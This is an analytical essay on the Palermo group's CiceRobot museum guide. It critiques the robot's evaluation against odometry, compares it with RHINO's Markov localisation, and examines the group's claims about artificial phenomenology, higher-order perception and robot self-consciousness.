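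Drift of this kind is normal in odometry, because small errors in heading lead to large errors in position. A robot whose heading is off by two degrees will be about 35 centimetres off its line after ten metres. The paths may have come together again because a constant heading error rotates the robot's whole path around its starting point. The gap would then close as the robot returned to base, even if the odometry had not become more accurate.

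The graph shows how far apart the two paths were, but not whether either was correct. The full system was probably closer to the intended route, since only it could correct its drift. The size of its advantage is unknown because Chella and Macaluso did not report the robot's true position at any point, which they could have measured with marks on the floor.

The paper also does not report how many runs were made. The same robot with the same software would not follow an identical path on every run, so a reader needs to know how much its runs normally vary before interpreting the difference between two systems. The paper also does not report collisions, missed stops, or whether the hall was full or empty during the test.

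### Phenomenology or localisation

In 2009 Chella and Gaglio drew the much broader conclusion that a robot with "artificial phenomenology" (the loop and the expected images it generates) performs complex tasks "better and more precisely" than an "unconscious" reactive robot. They reported no new experiment to support this. Instead, they described the earlier comparison with odometry alone, reusing wording from the 2007 paper.

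That comparison cannot support the conclusion, because the full system could correct its position by looking at the building and the reactive robot could not. Almost any reliable external correction, such as matching laser readings to a floor plan, should also have beaten odometry. CiceRobot carried a laser rangefinder, so the group had the hardware to test a fairer baseline.

They also had a published example to follow in the earlier museum guide RHINO. *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* covers the six days that it spent in a crowded museum, the Deutsches Museum Bonn, in mid-1997. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1998), in *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot*, describe how RHINO kept track of its position. It used Markov localisation, which assigns a probability to every possible position l and updates it whenever a sensor reading s arrives:

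P(l | s) = α P(s | l) P(l)

Here P(l) is the probability before the reading, P(s | l) is the probability of getting that reading at l, and α makes the results add up to 1. When the robot moves, a second equation shifts the probabilities to match and blurs them to allow for errors in the movement. A particle filter does the same two operations in its weighting and prediction steps. The main difference is that RHINO's software stored its probabilities in a fine grid instead of a cloud of guesses. Fox and colleagues give the usual cell width as 10 to 40 centimetres.

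RHINO also compared its sensor readings with those predicted from its map. Its software generated "virtual" distance readings for obstacles its sensors could not detect, such as glass cases, and combined them with the real readings to avoid collisions. Burgard and colleagues explained all of this as probabilistic reasoning, without needing a theory of consciousness.

They also dealt directly with crowds. If visitors lined up in front of the robot, basic Markov localisation would conclude that it was facing a wall. RHINO's designers added a filter based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For each distance reading, the software calculated the change

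ΔH = H(before) − H(after), where H = −∫ P(l) log P(l) dl

and accepted the reading only if ΔH was positive, meaning that the reading had made the robot more certain of its position. This works while the robot roughly knows where it is, because a reading that a person has caused will usually conflict with the map. Once the robot is lost, the same filter can reject the readings that would correct it, so the designers also let through a few readings at random. Chella and Macaluso describe no comparable treatment of people who block the camera's view.

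Burgard and colleagues checked RHINO's position against 118 randomly chosen reference locations and found an error consistently below 15 centimetres. They knew of only one occasion in six days when the error exceeded the robot's 30-centimetre safety margin, after a partial loss of sensing. They also compared the method with and without the entropy filter and found that without it, the method would often have lost track of the robot in large crowds. These tests give stronger evidence than the CiceRobot test because they measure accuracy directly and isolate the effect of one component.

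Chella and his co-authors could reply that they never claimed the robot had real experiences. If "artificial phenomenology" is only a name for the loop, then "unconscious" means only "without the loop", and their conclusion is that a robot with the loop navigates better than one without it. That is probably true, but it is a result about position tracking.

Localisation is only part of what the loop does. The same 3D model also lets the robot simulate its actions and describe the scene, whereas RHINO had separate modules for localisation, mapping and planning. A graph of the distance between two paths does not measure the benefits of this difference in design.

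A bolder reply would be to accept that RHINO also had a simple form of perceptual awareness. This would be consistent, but it would extend the term to many ordinary robots and leave CiceRobot with no special claim to it. Requiring an expected image of the scene, rather than expected distances, would exclude RHINO. But the requirement would need a reason other than navigation, because RHINO found its way through a crowded museum without such images.

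Chella himself later complained, with Manzotti in *Artificial Consciousness* (2011), that researchers give the boxes in their architectures suggestive names. They insisted that such labels are claims "that must be justified elsewhere". Applying that standard to "artificial phenomenology" would mean comparing two robots that track their position equally well, only one of which generates images of what it expects to see.

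## How higher-order perception was meant to give the robot self-consciousness

The perception loop tracked the robot's place in the hall but did not represent the robot as something that perceives. The Palermo group wanted to add that representation. In *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2008) distinguish the robot's immediate perception of the outer world (first-order perception) from its perception of its own inner world (higher-order perception). They propose that robot self-consciousness is based on higher-order perception.

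The term "higher-order perception" is also used for a theory in the philosophy of mind that David Armstrong and William Lycan defended. On their view, a mental state such as seeing red is conscious when the mind also perceives that state, through a kind of inner sense. The Palermo version is geometric and adds new points to the conceptual space.

Chella and Gaglio had presented the idea in Arlington in 2007 as a way to make a robot introspective. They listed questions from the AI pioneer John McCarthy that a robot might ask about itself, such as what it is doing, whether it has ever performed a certain action, and what one of its beliefs depends on.

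### From seeing a column to having seen it

The conceptual space already contained a knoxel for the robot, but that knoxel described the robot only as a moving shape, in the same format as a visitor or an armchair. A second-order knoxel represents an agent that perceives, which according to Chella and colleagues can be the robot itself, a person, or another robot capable of introspection. In Chella and Gaglio's version, a second-order knoxel at time t describes the robot's perception of its own conceptual space a moment earlier, at t − δ.

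Here is an invented example in which δ is one second and the robot passes a column. The notation is only illustrative.

| Time | New point | What it represents | Possible statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First-order | A column to the robot's left | Left_of(robot, c1) |
| 1 s | Second-order | The robot perceiving the column at 0 s | Perceived(robot, c1, 0) |
| 2 s | Third-order | The robot, at 1 s, perceiving its earlier perception | Perceived(robot, Perceived(robot, c1, 0), 1) |

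The second-order point adds a record of the robot's own perceiving, which a stored scene lacks. Suppose the robot mistook a shadow for a column and later corrected the error. It should delete the column from its model of the hall, but if it also keeps a record of having perceived one, it can represent its own mistake.

Chella and Gaglio link higher-order knoxels to "meta-predicates" in the linguistic area, which describe the robot perceiving itself and its own actions. They expect geometry to help mainly with introspection about perception, and they leave more abstract questions largely to the linguistic area. Those questions probably include McCarthy's about what a belief depends on.

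Points for other people raise a further difficulty. The robot can directly access its own earlier conceptual space, but it would have to infer a visitor's perceptions from clues such as where the visitor is standing and looking. The robot would therefore use the same kind of point to store both records of its own perceptions and guesses about a visitor's.

### What ran on CiceRobot

The evidence that higher-order perception ran on CiceRobot is thin. In their 2005 AISB paper, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote that the robot, after finishing its tasks, could remember its whole sequence of actions through "the higher-order c-knoxels generated during its operation". This implies that the software produced higher-order c-knoxels, but they did not show one or describe a case in which one changed what the robot did. They showed the robot's log of its orders, plans and difficulties, but a program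 can write a log like that without higher-order c-knoxels.

The 2007 talk illustrated ordinary recognition with examples such as a hammer and an arm seizing an object, but explained introspection only with diagrams. The abstract of the 2008 paper gives the notion of second-order points as the paper's result and mentions no trial.

In *A Robot Architecture Based on Higher Order Perception Loop* (2009), Chella reported that the group had implemented and tested an architecture of this kind in a project on a robot guide for Palermo's botanical garden. CiceRobot had worked in that garden, but the project may have used a different robot. *A Brain Inspired Architecture for an Outdoor Robot Guide*, by Barone, Macaluso and colleagues, describes a guide for the same garden that allocated its resources using an emotional model of attention and effort. Neither abstract gives a result for higher-order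 perception.

The group may therefore have programmed part of the design on CiceRobot by 2005, and they later implemented some version of it for the garden. The museum experiments provide no evidence that the design worked.

### The memory problem

A robot can perceive its earlier conceptual spaces only if it has stored them. In 2005, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote that a "flow of consciousness" would require the robot to store, at every moment, the information from all its conceptual spaces since its life began. They considered this hard to do because a robot's memory is limited. Chella and Gaglio still listed it as an open problem in 2007.

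How fast the memory grows depends on how the robot stores its past. Let c be the size of one scene. If the robot stores each scene once and later points simply refer back to it, n scenes take up nc. But if each new conceptual space contains its own copy of every earlier one, including the copies inside those, its size is

S(n) = c + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n−1) = c × 2ⁿ⁻¹

and doubles with every new scene.

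If a scene contains 20 moving shapes, each described by 44 four-byte numbers, it takes up about 3.5 kilobytes. A robot that records one scene per second, storing each scene only once, needs about 100 megabytes for an eight-hour day. A 200-gigabyte disk, affordable in 2005, would therefore last more than five years. With nested copies, the robot would need about 2 × 10²¹ bytes by the end of the first minute.

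Storage space is therefore a manageable problem if the software uses references, but finding the relevant memory quickly enough to use it would be harder. To check whether it has met a similar blocked path before, the robot must compare the present scene with thousands or millions of old ones. The authors suggested investigating a way for the robot to summarise its experiences, which they still described as future work in 2008.

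Self-consciousness probably doesn't require a complete record either. People forget most of what they perceive, and patients with severe amnesia can still think and talk about themselves. A long memory matters more for Chella and Gaglio's further aim, a coherent narrative of the robot's whole life, and even that could leave out most details.

### Consciousness in the conceptual area

The group also made claims about consciousness that did not depend on higher-order perception. In 2005, they located the robot's consciousness in the conceptual area, citing the linguist Ray Jackendoff's intermediate-level theory. Jackendoff held that people are aware only of representations at a level between low-level sensory processing and thought itself. The group treated the conceptual area as the robot's equivalent of that level because it lies between the sensors and the symbols.

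Jackendoff's middle level, though, is a 2½-D representation, which describes visible surfaces from the viewer's position, whereas the Palermo group followed Marr and used complete 3D shapes. The group acknowledged the difference, but it weakens the support they can take from Jackendoff, because his theory is about a particular kind of representation, not any representation at the middle level.

They also compared the conceptual space to the global workspace in the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory. *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008) explains that many parallel processes compete to place information in this workspace, which then broadcasts the winning information to all the others. CiceRobot's conceptual space let low-level and high-level processes exchange information, but the 2005 paper does not describe a competition for entry, so it is unclear why only some of the robot's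 knoxels would be conscious. The group's "focus of attention" might have limited which ones were.

Their labels for planning are also inconsistent. They called linguistic planning conscious because the robot could follow its own inferences through symbols anchored in the conceptual area, and associative planning unconscious because the robot had access only to the results. Yet on the trip from room B to room G, the robot first made a purely symbolic plan and then simulated it. They described this as alternating between "unconscious planning and conscious imaginations", which appears to make the symbolic step the unconscious one. Perhaps they meant that a symbolic plan becomes conscious only when the robot simulates it. In that case, it no longer matters whether the plan came from language or association.

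### The five axioms

The Palermo group used Aleksander and Dunmall's axioms as its standard. Gamez sets out the five mechanisms that Aleksander and Dunmall considered minimally necessary for consciousness, and the right-hand column below matches them to CiceRobot.

| Axiom | What the system must do | Closest part of CiceRobot |
|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Represent elements of the world and their location | Knoxels |
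| Imagination | Recall parts of the world or create sensations like them | Simulated situations |
| Attention | Select what to depict or imagine | Focus of attention |
| Planning | Control sequences of states to plan actions | Planning by imagination |
| Emotion | Evaluate planned actions and so determine what to do | Emotional valuations |

Emotion is the weakest match. The authors suggest emotional valuation as one possible way to choose between actions, but none of their tour examples uses it. Their introduction includes emotion among the capacities of a conscious agent, but their concluding list omits it.

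Even if CiceRobot met all of Aleksander's axioms, that would not settle whether it was conscious, because the axioms may be necessary without being sufficient, and Aleksander presented them as preliminary. Gamez distinguishes machines that have the cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness from machines that have experiences. He compares a simulation of fear to a computer model of the gold price, which contains no gold. CiceRobot fits the first category, cognitive modelling, reasonably well. Placing it in the second would require evidence that the axioms are correct, which a robot built to satisfy them cannot provide.

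### Artificial qualia

In 2009, Chella and Gaglio instead proposed that the robot's "phenomenal experience" was the process of building an expected image and matching it to the camera's. This is closer to Jackendoff's theory, because the expected image shows the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

On the paper's first page, the researchers wrote that they were not interested in establishing whether robots could have real phenomenal experiences. Later, when they asked whether the robot had "some phenomenal experience" during its missions, they answered that the matching process "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot" and described it as "altogether conscious to the robot".

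Most of these sentences are compatible with the disclaimer if the reader adds "artificial" before "experience" and "conscious". But Chella and Gaglio also claimed that the image, once matched to the sensor data, "accounts for the understanding of the perceptive conscious experience". A metaphor cannot explain conscious experience, so accepting the disclaimer means setting this claim aside.

They added that the robot needed no homunculus, an inner observer who watches the image, because the image was itself the end result of the process. This avoids having to explain how the observer sees. But the image can then matter only through what the software does with it, and the published matching method uses only its vertical edges, so if the whole image is the robot's experience, much of that experience has no effect on the robot.

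The 2005 paper had said that a robot's awareness would differ from a person's because people have no laser rangefinder, odometer or Wi-Fi link. It cited the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat, and speculated about a consciousness distributed across a network of robots. The artificial qualia of 2009, by contrast, were views of a hall much like those a human visitor would have.

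### From self-representation to self-consciousness

CiceRobot's higher-order points would need to do more than record its earlier states to make it self-conscious. A computer that backs up its disk every night also keeps such a record, but hardly anyone would call it self-conscious.

At the least, the robot would have to treat the agent in the record as itself. A programmer can label one point "robot" and another "visitor", but the labels mean nothing to the robot unless its software uses the two points differently. For example, the robot should change its own plans if the record shows that it misjudged a doorway, but it might offer help if a visitor did.

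A standard objection to Armstrong and Lycan's theory is that perceiving a stone does not make the stone conscious, so it is not obvious why perceiving an inner state should make that state conscious. Defenders can reply that perceiving something makes it conscious only if it is a mental state. But the Palermo group then needed to show that a knoxel is a mental state and not just data.

In their 2005 survey, Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance discussed heterophenomenology, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of treating people's reports of their experiences as data without assuming that the reports are correct. They thought it would be interesting to see how CiceRobot could be developed to support such reports, and warned that language would have to play a larger part in the robot's ongoing activity than labelling its surroundings or helping it plan.

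Meta-predicates could have been a step in this direction, since they would let the robot state that it had perceived a column. But CiceRobot could list an armchair because its stored model contained one, so it could also report seeing an armchair it had never recognised. And if the designers wrote the rule that turns a second-order point into "I saw a column", the sentence would show only that the rule works. An unscripted report that the robot had noticed a mistake in its earlier perception would be more informative.

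*Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a collective review of a book edited by Chella and Manzotti, contained the sharpest published criticism. Each chapter had a single reviewer, so the nine co-authors did not necessarily agree. The reviewer of Chella's chapter on CiceRobot found the engineering competent but saw no reason to call its "conscious perception loop" conscious. Chella had described a new generation of robots that could choose their own goals and act in unfamiliar environments, and the reviewer replied that Lego robots in first-year courses already did both. The reviewer of Gaglio's chapter asked how "the self of the robot" fitted into the system, and noted that this was the briefest part of the chapter.

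### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. On this view, the backup comparison fails if the robot's higher-order points play the role that self-awareness plays in people. Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) take a similar position on imagination in *The inner world of a simple robot*. They argue that human brains create the appearance of an inner world by simulating behaviour and perception, and that there is an initial case that a robot with the same ability has an inner world in the same sense.

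Gamez describes an experiment in which Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow "blindfolded" a small simulated robot and fed its own predictions back to it in place of sensor readings. The robot behaved much as it had with real readings.

Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance mention a related argument from Sloman and Chrisley. If researchers could explain why a system finds it useful to think of itself as having qualia, they might have gone a long way towards explaining what it is to have them. This would give higher-order perception a purpose, because a robot must represent its inner states before it can form beliefs about them.

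Peter Farleigh questioned functionalism in the book that Aleksander and colleagues reviewed. He imagined cutting all the connections between a brain's neurons and using external devices to stimulate each neuron at exactly the usual time. The pattern of activity would be the same, but the neurons would no longer cause one another to fire. Farleigh argued that it is hard to say either that this brain would have the same experiences or that it would not, and concluded that functionalists rely on too simple a notion of causation.

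Even if functionalism is correct, the causal role of CiceRobot's higher-order points remains to be shown. One plausible role, suggested in 2005, was to help the robot learn from remembered successes and avoid situations that had been dangerous. Sending the robot on the same tours with and without the higher-order points, and counting how often it repeated a mistake, could have tested this. Fewer repeated mistakes with the points would have shown that the robot used information about its own past, which is the part of self-consciousness that functionalists can most easily measure.

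### Robots that talk to themselves

Chella later turned to inner speech, the silent talk with which people plan, remember and comment on their own actions. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a route to robot self-awareness. Work by Luc Steels, described in a 2005 survey by Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, was a precedent. Steels's artificial agents checked a sentence before using it by feeding it back into their own language-interpreting system. He argued that this loop helps explain the inner voice.

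Inner speech might also ease the memory problem. According to Aleksander and colleagues, Domenico Parisi argued in the same 2007 book that self-generated words can be more economical than full mental images. A sentence such as "I mistook a shadow for a column" takes a few dozen bytes, compared with 3.5 kilobytes for the scene in the earlier example, and keeps the part most likely to be useful later.
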